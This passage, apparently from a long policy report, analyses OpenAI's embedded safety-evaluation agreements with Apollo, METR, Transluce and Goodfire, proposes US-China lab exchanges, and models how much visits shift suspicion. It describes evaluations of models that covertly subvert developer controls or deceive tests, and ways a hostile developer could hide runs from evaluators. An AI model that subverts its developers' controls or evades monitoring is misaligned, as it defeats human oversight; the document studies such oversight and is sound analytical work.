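A company can still hide a project from evaluators with employee-like access by hiding it from most of its employees. With such access, an evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would learn what a well-placed researcher knows, including gossip and complaints, but not what a few executives have agreed with a government. The access does make secrecy harder, since the company has to keep the project from its own staff.

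### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. That same week, California sued the company over incidents that the state's attorney general called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI added that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A hostile company under the same pressure would probably also have signed something, so the existence of the agreements is weak evidence of good intentions, and their terms are more informative.

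The four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion.
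- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is judging whether the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training would catch problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that makes tools for looking inside AI models, is using them to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to the newsletter thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. A hostile developer would also want its models debugged. Because Goodfire isn't there to check OpenAI's claims about itself, such a developer could use the same arrangement and hide anything that Goodfire's tools did not touch.

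METR has more freedom. OpenAI picked the training run, but within it METR can decide what to search for and which experiments to try, using intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A hostile developer could confine its problems to other runs, but it would have less room to do so than if it had picked an obscure run by hand, because an outsider with enough information could check whether the chosen run was the largest.

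#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff work on site with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected safety tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

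OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but former OpenAI researchers, who would know best where to look, are also the candidates most likely to have a conflict of interest.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A visiting delegation could copy this reporting requirement more easily than any other term in these agreements. A hostile developer could still refuse access, but its refusals would be public, and readers could compare them with those of other companies.

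OpenAI may also redact confidential information from the report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Under these terms, a hostile developer could hide its most worrying behaviour from the public by not releasing the model that shows it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and it is a useful check on executives who want to suppress a result. It would be less useful to a foreign government, which would have no more reason to trust OpenAI's board than its management.

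#### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess four claims, which Apollo had already set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) as claims that any developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
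2. Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. It has never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, the company would detect the reasoning.

The first three are negative claims, and the third covers every internal use of the model. The fourth is about a situation that may never have arisen.

To test these claims, Apollo can read relevant code and training data, see reinforcement learning records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and question intermediate versions of the models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. The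 promise is hard to enforce because the evaluators can't see what OpenAI withholds, so they can't check whether its reason is valid.

Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, a right it calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood did not have this right in their monitoring exercise.

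The rule on information from employees is stricter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may discuss confidential matters with, though Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations have to go on record. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

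If approved staff tell Apollo ten things it can't verify, two of them damaging, a hostile company could confirm the eight harmless statements and decline to confirm the other two. Apollo could then report two refusals, but not what they were about. Readers would have reason to be suspicious, but a clever company would also decline to confirm a few harmless statements to make refusals look routine.

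The rule for employees who are not on the list but approach the evaluators may matter more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company therefore learns who wants to talk, and the employee knows this in advance. Apollo will talk to many more people than Rossel could at Theresienstadt, but under these rules an OpenAI employee with something damaging to say cannot tell Apollo privately and would have to become a whistleblower instead.

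Apollo also works on OpenAI's computers. A host that can log which files an evaluator opens doesn't need to watch her in person. A hostile host could learn from the log what she suspected and tamper with the evidence before she reached it. Apollo could make this harder by asking OpenAI on the first day for hashes of the relevant records, which would expose any later change.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

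Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be valuable because they would be very hard to fake, like the product team's complaint in the earlier example.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired. According to thezvi, they had worked closely on METR's break-in report and were fired ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three say that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why the company was haggling over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote. The three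 may hold a grudge, but they know what an OpenAI employee can see, and their account is consistent with Transluce's statement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other staff more careful about what they tell Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

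OpenAI also has real secrets to protect. Soni and Mehraj note that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Those worries can explain the company laptops and some redactions. They explain less well why Apollo must report an employee's approach before the conversation starts. OpenAI could protect its secrets nearly as well by telling staff which subjects are off limits and having Apollo report such conversations to the board's committee afterwards.

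#### The quarrel over one part of one model

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and could ask for more.

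Both men may be describing the same access. Apollo's first report is about what training rewarded, so starting with one training run makes some sense. But a single run can't support the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. If the access is still this narrow when Apollo starts on its second report, OpenAI's description of it as initial will be much less convincing.

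The engineer could estimate how much access to one training run should change an evaluator's suspicion. Suppose a company trained its models in 20 runs, and that a company with something to hide had rewarded deception in two of them. Evaluators who see one run chosen at random have a 10% chance of finding the problem, and a clean result lowers a 50% suspicion only to 47%. The largest run may be a better choice. If there is a 50% chance that the problem would show up there, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 33%. Both figures assume that the company didn't check the runs first and offer a clean one.

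A narrow assessment can be useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. In four months, six people are better placed to test whether a particular training run rewarded subversion than whether OpenAI's models are loyal. The danger is that investors and legislators will hear only that independent experts have been inside OpenAI. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. A hostile developer could accept that result, especially if few people read the report.

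Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how reasonable the two have been. Apollo's right to talk about its conditions has already been somewhat useful, because the public learned of the disagreement within three weeks of the announcement. A company with bad intentions would have wanted to keep the disagreement private. Chen's complaint about the timing suggests that OpenAI would have preferred that too, but so would many well-meaning companies in the middle of a negotiation.

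Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, had warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of Apollo's own standard for a credible evaluation. Apollo accepted them as a first step towards broader rights. If Apollo had refused, it might have won better terms, or OpenAI might have found a less demanding evaluator. The ICRC faced much the same choice over Theresienstadt, but Apollo can publish its objections while the work is going on.

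### The arrangements compared

The table has "unclear" where the parties' announcements and the press reports don't settle the point. But in practice the host can end any of these arrangements by withdrawing a pass, a laptop or an account.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evidence | Unannounced requests and private interviews | Right to publish and to disclose redactions | Who pays and who can end it |
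|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The tester writes the questions; the host supplies the models | Any question to the model; no interviews | Both companies published results | Payment unclear; either company could cut off access |
| METR at Anthropic, three weeks | METR, within the systems that Anthropic opened | Unclear | A public summary; a redacted report for some METR staff | Payment unclear; Anthropic controls access |
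| Break-in inquiry at OpenAI, six days | OpenAI held the records; the investigators searched them | Further days by invitation; interviews unclear | A public report, with a statement on whether redactions mattered | Payment unclear; OpenAI controlled the visits |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, three weeks | The evaluators, within the code and documents that OpenAI opened | Some technical staff; evaluators accompanied on site | A broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions | Payment unclear; OpenAI controlled access |
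| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | OpenAI, within agreed models, periods and claims | Apollo can ask for more; approved staff only, with formal talks on record | Two reports; Apollo may explain the effect of redactions | Payment unclear; OpenAI controls access |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI picks the run; METR picks what to examine in it | Free choice within the run; interviews unclear | Unclear | Payment unclear; OpenAI controls access |
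| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI | Transluce can ask for more and will publish refusals; approved staff only | Its own report, without internal-only models; it may say whether restrictions mattered | No fee, but OpenAI covers costs; OpenAI controls access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Payment unclear; OpenAI controls access |

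None of these arrangements gives evaluators both a free choice of evidence and private access to staff. METR's run comes closest to a free choice of evidence. The limits are stated most openly in the agreements with Apollo and Transluce.

### A loyal model and a hostile developer

Most of this work tests whether an AI model obeys its developer. Apollo's four claims are about models that subvert their developers, and the same worry motivates METR's search for misbehaviour and Transluce's review of tests for deception. The evaluators largely assume that the developer wants to know whether its model is disobedient.

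This leaves a large gap for someone trying to judge the developer's intentions. Suppose a company secretly trains a model to break into its rivals' networks, and the model does exactly as its managers ask. The model subverts nobody inside the company, so all four of Apollo's claims could be true of it. A hostile developer would have good reason to welcome Apollo's help in making sure that the model followed orders.

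The evaluators could still notice such a model by accident, while reading training data or talking to staff, and a company with a project like that would probably want to keep them away from it. Long stays by capable evaluators therefore carry some risk for a company with bad intentions, so allowing them is stronger evidence of good intentions than giving an escorted tour. But OpenAI's agreements limit that risk by fixing in advance which models and periods they cover.

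thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That question is about the company's conduct, and an evaluator would need to see what happened when a safety test and a release date came into conflict. OpenAI and Transluce intend to come closer to it in a further assessment of about eight weeks early in 2027, when Transluce is to receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. The most informative case would be a release that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of a test, provided that Transluce, and not OpenAI, chose which decision to examine.

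## Exchanges between American and Chinese AI developers

Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Researchers from an American developer who spent a week at a Chinese one, or the reverse, would have no comparable body to turn to. Such visits would probably also need approval from both governments, which are still working out how to discuss AI with each other.

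### What contact there is

The first official talks took place in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two sides had made little progress by mid-September.

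On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to the United States. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

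The two governments disagree on when this dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said the first session had already taken place as part of September's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US administration called the November meeting the first. If China treats AI as a trade subject, its negotiators will find it natural to bring up chips, and the talks could end as the Geneva talks did.

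Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or how an alert would be handled. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese news site udn gave the date of the next session as 27 November. On 5 December it was still unclear from public reports whether that session had taken place or been postponed.

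Scholars and former officials have met more regularly. In November 2025, more than 30 people met in Dubai for the 13th round of one unofficial dialogue, where they worked through scenarios and tried to agree on what "loss of control" means (Tsinghua CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). A semi-official dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, which included Chinese agencies and the Asia Society, also had AI on its agenda (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

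Developers are mostly missing from these accounts. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, calls the lack of private-sector involvement a gap in the proposed alert system. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a dialogue that would include technical officials and industry representatives from both sides.

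#### The visit that the companies declined

In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. It was the first such visit in seven years. They met officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but leading technology companies declined to see them. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) quotes the vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, as saying of the refusals, "that is itself a data point".

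The Chinese companies' refusals to meet the commission are weak evidence of their intentions. The commission's annual report covers China's military and economic development, and Congress may use it to write new restrictions, so even a well-intentioned Chinese company would have had little to gain from a meeting. If 90% of benign companies and 95% of hostile ones would have refused, a refusal raises the probability that a company is hostile from 50% to 51%. Analysts also told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, in which case the companies may not have made the decision themselves.

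### Whether contact is worth having

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, thinks talks about restraint are close to pointless. He said in September that China had already rejected slowing down. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, saying that nobody could check whether China kept an AI commitment the way Washington once checked Soviet nuclear commitments.

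Sacks is mostly right about a promise to slow down. It is a claim about what isn't happening in any data centre a country uses, and no present tool could confirm that. But an incident channel doesn't need the same proof. If China conceals an accident, the United States is no worse off than it would be without the channel, as long as it doesn't take silence to mean that no accident happened. Sacks also assumes that successful cheating would bring an enormous advantage when he warns against handing China "the whole ball game". As in the earlier arms-control example, somebody who expects a smaller or slower advantage can accept weaker checks than he can.

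Many Chinese commentators suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. The Associated Press reports that the state-run Global Times called Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion has some basis because the essay asked for both cooperation and export controls. Amodei may sincerely want both, but when someone who wants to slow China down also offers to cooperate on safety, a Chinese official can't easily tell which aim the offer serves.

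Some former American officials have made it easier to suspect American visitors of gathering intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), they defend the dialogue on the grounds that it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to put to a sceptical Congress, but a Chinese security service would expect American visitors to be seeking the same insight.

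A social media account linked to state media wrote before the September summit that substantive discussions could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. The agreements that American companies have since made with outside evaluators meet a small part of this condition. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises the views of a Chinese expert who wants exchanges on incident reporting and model testing methods to be reciprocal and limited to a few high-risk subjects. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington alone defines.

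Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", because it is based on vulnerabilities they share. Designated contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Such lines of communication have a poor record, though. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Harjani thinks the alert system would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments would use it well.

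Washington could offer something in return for better access, as it arguably did when it gave North Korea food and was allowed to inspect tunnels there. China has most wanted chips, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades them for safety commitments. Both sides therefore have to find the exchange itself worthwhile, which limits how much either can ask of the other.

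### The Safe AI Forum's joint paper

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers examine what the two countries could check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification would let each country pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them. They draw on lessons from past cooperation to identify the possibilities for verification and its limits.

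They turn a broad goal of AI governance into concrete claims that somebody could check, and then ask how to check them. They distinguish three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. A tool like FlashProve seems to belong with proofs, a device that records a data centre's traffic with infrastructure, and a laboratory visit with oversight. If the approaches are complementary, visitors shouldn't expect oversight to replace the other two, and a visit hasn't necessarily failed if it doesn't rule out secret training.

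Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. That addresses half of Sacks's complaint that "we can't verify", which is partly about tools nobody has finished building. It doesn't address the other half, because governments can refuse to be checked even if twelve researchers agree on what is worth checking.

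Past cooperation suggests that sharing an interest in the subject is more important than warm relations. American and Russian weapons scientists both wanted to secure Russia's nuclear material, whereas the American and Chinese sides at Geneva wanted to discuss different things. Before any visit, the two developers should therefore exchange one-page statements of what they hope to learn, and cancel the visit if these describe different purposes.

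### How accusations of copying raise the price

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, is the subject that would most disturb a visit. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. Anthropic says it has seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it links to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and links part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing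 could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributed them to changes in architecture.

Visiting Chinese researchers could collect too few answers from an American company's models to justify keeping them away. Four visitors who each asked a model 200 questions a day for five days would collect 4,000 answers, if the host let them keep any. Anthropic's figure is 50,000 times larger. The greater danger is that visitors could learn about the company's methods, including how it detects copying. An American host should keep that subject off the programme, and it can show a model's raw reasoning on a screen without letting anyone copy it.

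A Chinese company has the opposite fear, that American visitors will look for evidence of copying. The US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and China's commerce ministry says it did so without any factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. A visitor who recognised her own company's phrasing in a training file could help bring about further sanctions. So a Chinese company that had copied answers would want to keep visitors away from its data, even if it wanted both countries to hold back on dangerous AI. A company that had copied nothing might do the same for fear of a false accusation.

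This makes refusals harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the refusal over the minutes raised a 50% suspicion to 77%. If the dispute over copying leads 80% of benign companies to refuse, a similar refusal would raise it only to 56%.

The two companies could agree that visitors will not report anything they notice about the origin of training data. Each government would have to accept this too, and a visitor who might face questions from her own intelligence service can't promise much confidentiality. Leaving training data out of the visit would be simpler. That gives up useful evidence, but a visit that includes the data will probably not happen.

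### A week in each other's laboratories

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each send four safety researchers to the other for a week. The hosts approve the names and topics a month ahead, and escorts stay with the visitors throughout. Both visits happen in the same week, so neither company can send its researchers and then refuse to host the other's. The visitors use the host's computers, bring no phones into the laboratory, and do not see model weights or training data.

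The exchanges should focus on how each company tests whether a model tries to evade human control. A July 2026 Carnegie Endowment analysis lists evading human control and discovering new pathogens among the capabilities whose testing the two countries would benefit most from discussing. Pathogen tests contain dangerous knowledge, and discussing hacking tests would make both governments nervous. Tests for loss of control carry less of either risk, and participants in the unofficial dialogue in Dubai have already done some of the work on terms.

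On Monday each host explains what it tests for and hands over a list of 20 experiments from the past year. The visitors spend the next two days on the records of one experiment, including what the company changed as a result. On Thursday the host reruns that experiment while they watch. On Friday the two teams write a joint account of what they saw. Either side may record a disagreement in it, and the visitors list every request the host turned down.

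#### What the week could show

The visit could support the claim that the two teams share a concern, but this would be limited evidence of the company's intentions. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called publicly in July for urgent action on the risks of more general AI, and Tsinghua CISS sees a similar consensus emerging among Chinese laboratory leaders. Five days of technical conversation would tell the visitors more than public statements, which are easy to make, because it is hard to improvise answers about failed experiments or why a team dropped a method. But a hostile company can employ sincerely worried researchers, so the visitors would learn about the team and very little about what its managers would do with a decisive lead.

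The visitors would learn more about whether the company has a real testing programme. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the programme exists mainly for show. If 95% of companies with a real programme would give a convincing week of demonstrations, and 40% of companies without one could stage such a week, then a convincing week lowers that chance to about 30%.

The exchange could not support the claim that the host has no hidden training run. A company with such a run would hold the same meetings and rerun the same experiment, so a visitor who thought a hidden run was 50% likely should still think so afterward. Moonshot rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Business Times source, so even a visitor with full access to its Beijing offices would probably not see them. American visitors may also wrongly treat the absence of Nvidia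 chips in a building as evidence that nobody is training a large model.

Accepting the exchange would also be weak evidence of a host's intentions, because it risks only a few days of technical lead. On these terms, the week is worth holding for the contacts, shared vocabulary and modest evidence about testing, but neither government should relax anything because of it.

#### Changing one term at a time

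The most useful change would be to let the visitors choose, on Thursday morning, which experiment the host reruns. In the original design, a company with a staged programme needs only one experiment that works. If it has prepared five of the 20 on its list and the visitors pick one at random, it has a 25% chance of being able to rerun it. A company with a real programme might have a 90% chance, falling short of 100% because code breaks and companies retire old models. A successful rerun then lowers the probability that the programme is staged from 30% to about 10%, and a failed one raises it to 76%. Because an honest host can also fail, the terms should allow a second attempt with a different experiment.

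A company that had prepared 15 of the 20 would pass three times in four, and passing would lower the suspicion only to 26%. But that company would already have done much of the work of a real programme.

A host will want to protect some experiments. If it may strike five from the list before the visitors choose, a company that is staging its results can keep its five prepared experiments among the remaining 15. A successful rerun then lowers the suspicion to 13%, compared with 10% without the strikes, so the test is only slightly weaker. The right to withhold projects did more harm in the earlier lottery because the company had something to hide. Here the company has to produce a result, and withholding other experiments doesn't help it do that.

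The table starts each suspicion at 50% and assumes that the visit goes smoothly.

| Term changed | Suspicion that the testing programme is staged | Suspicion of a hidden training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| Visitors choose one experiment of 20 | 10% | 50% |
| Visitors choose two | 3% | 50% |
| Visitors choose one after the host strikes five | 13% | 50% |
| Escorts leave for private talks with 20 staff | A little under 30% | 47% |

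The last row assumes that one employee in ten knows of a hidden run and that each who knows has a 5% chance of telling a foreign visitor. The 5% may be too high, because an employee who revealed a secret project to a foreign rival would risk her career, and possibly prison, in either country. The visitors would be asking staff to take a large risk for a gain of three percentage points, so they should probably use their bargaining power elsewhere.

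Visitors could instead bring their own test and run it on the host's model. This would show how the model behaves, but not whether the host tests it properly. Chinese visitors would gain more from this than American visitors, because leading American models are mostly closed and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Americans can run their tests at home and spend the week reading records and talking to staff. Identical terms can therefore benefit one side more than the other. The negotiators could let each team choose between an extra experiment and a day of testing.

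The developers could also repeat the week-long visit every six months with most of the same people. On the second visit, the visitors could check whether the host had fixed a weakness they saw on the first, and a host that staged its programme would have to keep staging it. Long contact between nuclear laboratories was informative for this reason. Repeat visits would do little about hidden runs, but the visitors might notice early if the host began refusing to discuss subjects it had once discussed freely.

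Exchanges could address the possibility of a hidden training run only if the host declared where it trains, opened those sites to monitoring equipment and accounted for nearly all their computing. This became much harder to ask of a Chinese company on 19 November, when the United States began requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A Chinese developer that told American visitors which foreign sites it used might lose access to them. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Even a benign company would therefore refuse to list its sites, so a refusal would give visitors almost no evidence about its intentions.

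## Reaching a judgement after the visit

After its researchers have spent a week at a foreign developer, a government still has to decide whether to sign an agreement with that developer. The visit may not have changed the government's estimate of a 50% chance that there is a hidden training run. Whether it should sign despite that risk depends on what it stands to gain and lose, which it can work out before the visit.

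### How sure a government needs to be

Say the agreement is a mutual promise not to train models above a certain size. Let G be what the government gains by keeping the promise with a benign host, compared with not keeping it, and L what it loses by keeping the promise with a hostile one. If b is the chance that the host is benign, cooperating pays on average when

b × G > (1 − b) × L, which means b > L / (L + G)

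The government needs to be more than 50% sure that the host is benign if the loss equals the gain, more than 75% sure if the loss is three times the gain, and more than 90% sure if the loss is nine times the gain.

The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, derive the same condition for two countries that would both prefer peace but fear each other. In their version, G is the value of the agreement minus what the government could gain by breaking its promise while the host keeps its own. Suppose the agreement is worth $10 billion to the government and a hostile host would cost it $4 billion. If the government could get $6 billion by cheating a trusting host, G is $4 billion and the threshold is 50%. If it could gain nothing by cheating, G would be $10 billion and the threshold 29%.

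They also consider a government that moves first and whose restraint the host may mistake for aggression. A benign host that makes this mistake retaliates, so the government suffers the loss anyway. The minimum probability that the host is benign is then L / (L + G) divided by the probability that the host reads the government's behaviour correctly. G is now the whole value of the agreement, because the host will answer aggression in kind. With equal stakes and one misreading in ten, the threshold rises from 50% to 56%. With a loss nine times the gain, it rises from 90% to 100%, so the government would have to be certain that the host is benign.

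### Which findings would change the decision

Once the government knows its threshold, it can check whether any result of the visit would take it across. In the earlier lottery, the delegation draws five of a company's 20 projects, and a clean visit leaves a 64% chance that the company is benign. Finding a forbidden project leaves no chance. A government that starts at 50% would act as follows:

| Confidence the government needs | No visit | Clean visit | Forbidden project found | Can the visit change the decision? |
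|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Sign | Sign | Refuse | Yes, it could stop a bad agreement |
| 60% | Refuse | Sign | Refuse | Yes, it could permit a good one |
| 90% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | No |

The visit is worth making only if it costs less than the government can expect to gain from it. If G is $1 billion and L is $1.5 billion, the threshold is 60%, and a government that signs only after a clean visit gains about $88 million on average.

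If the company picks the five projects, the government's estimate stays at 50% whatever the result, so the visit has no value as evidence at any threshold.

Before it leaves for the visit, the delegation should write one page that lists the possible findings and the decision that would follow from each. At least one plausible finding should lead to a refusal. Without such a page, a delegation that enjoyed its week can decide afterwards that whatever it saw was good enough. The host shouldn't see the page or know the government's threshold.

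No list covers everything. Nobody at Obolensk, for example, would have predicted a struggle over a torch. When something unexpected happens, each visitor can privately write down how likely it would have been with a benign host and with a hostile one, before the group discusses it.

### Mistakes that visitors are likely to make

#### Forgetting what nobody showed them

Selected evidence misleads people even when they know how it was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 that the participant had guessed, adding others if needed to bring the total revealed to three. Everyone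 had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

In one task the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average was 110. The 74 participants who had to allow for the missing numbers gave a median answer of 120, halfway between the best estimate and 130, the average of the visible numbers. A control group of 38, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, gave a median answer of 110.

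Many participants had apparently not thought of the missing numbers. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since nearly 80% of those asked could work out the average of numbers on one side of 100. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the error by about half, though making the sums harder increased it.

A delegation is in a worse position, because its host doesn't explain how it chose what to show. The delegation can give itself Enke's hint by starting every discussion with a list of what it asked for but did not see. It can also ask for a lighter programme, since a day of dense technical briefings leaves members little attention for what is missing.

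People also interpret silence too generously. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment in which 324 subjects played 45 rounds of a game about a secret number from 1 to 5. One player saw the number and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. That player earned more the higher the other player guessed, while the guesser earned more for accuracy. If the unravelling argument held, players would report every number above 1, and guessers would treat silence as a 1.

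About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 reported their number, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. When players had fixed roles and got no feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.73 and the guesses averaged 2.24, so players with a 2 earned more by hiding it. Guessers still guessed too high when they played both roles, and when the stakes were ten times higher.

Telling players the true number after every round corrected their guesses, which averaged 1.50 in the last 15 rounds against a true figure of 1.46. Enke found no benefit from feedback, perhaps because his participants received it on only six practice tasks. A delegation seldom learns what it was not allowed to see, so even years of visits may not make it more sceptical.

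In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found that people strongly neglected selection in an investment game where they learned from others' results, and that the neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. A government could make a similar mistake by reading the reports of earlier delegations and forgetting the hosts who admitted nobody. It is less clear how much to correct for this bias. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* cites experiments of this kind as evidence that people are too trusting, but notes that the experiments don't establish the exact rule people follow.

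#### Trusting an impression of honesty

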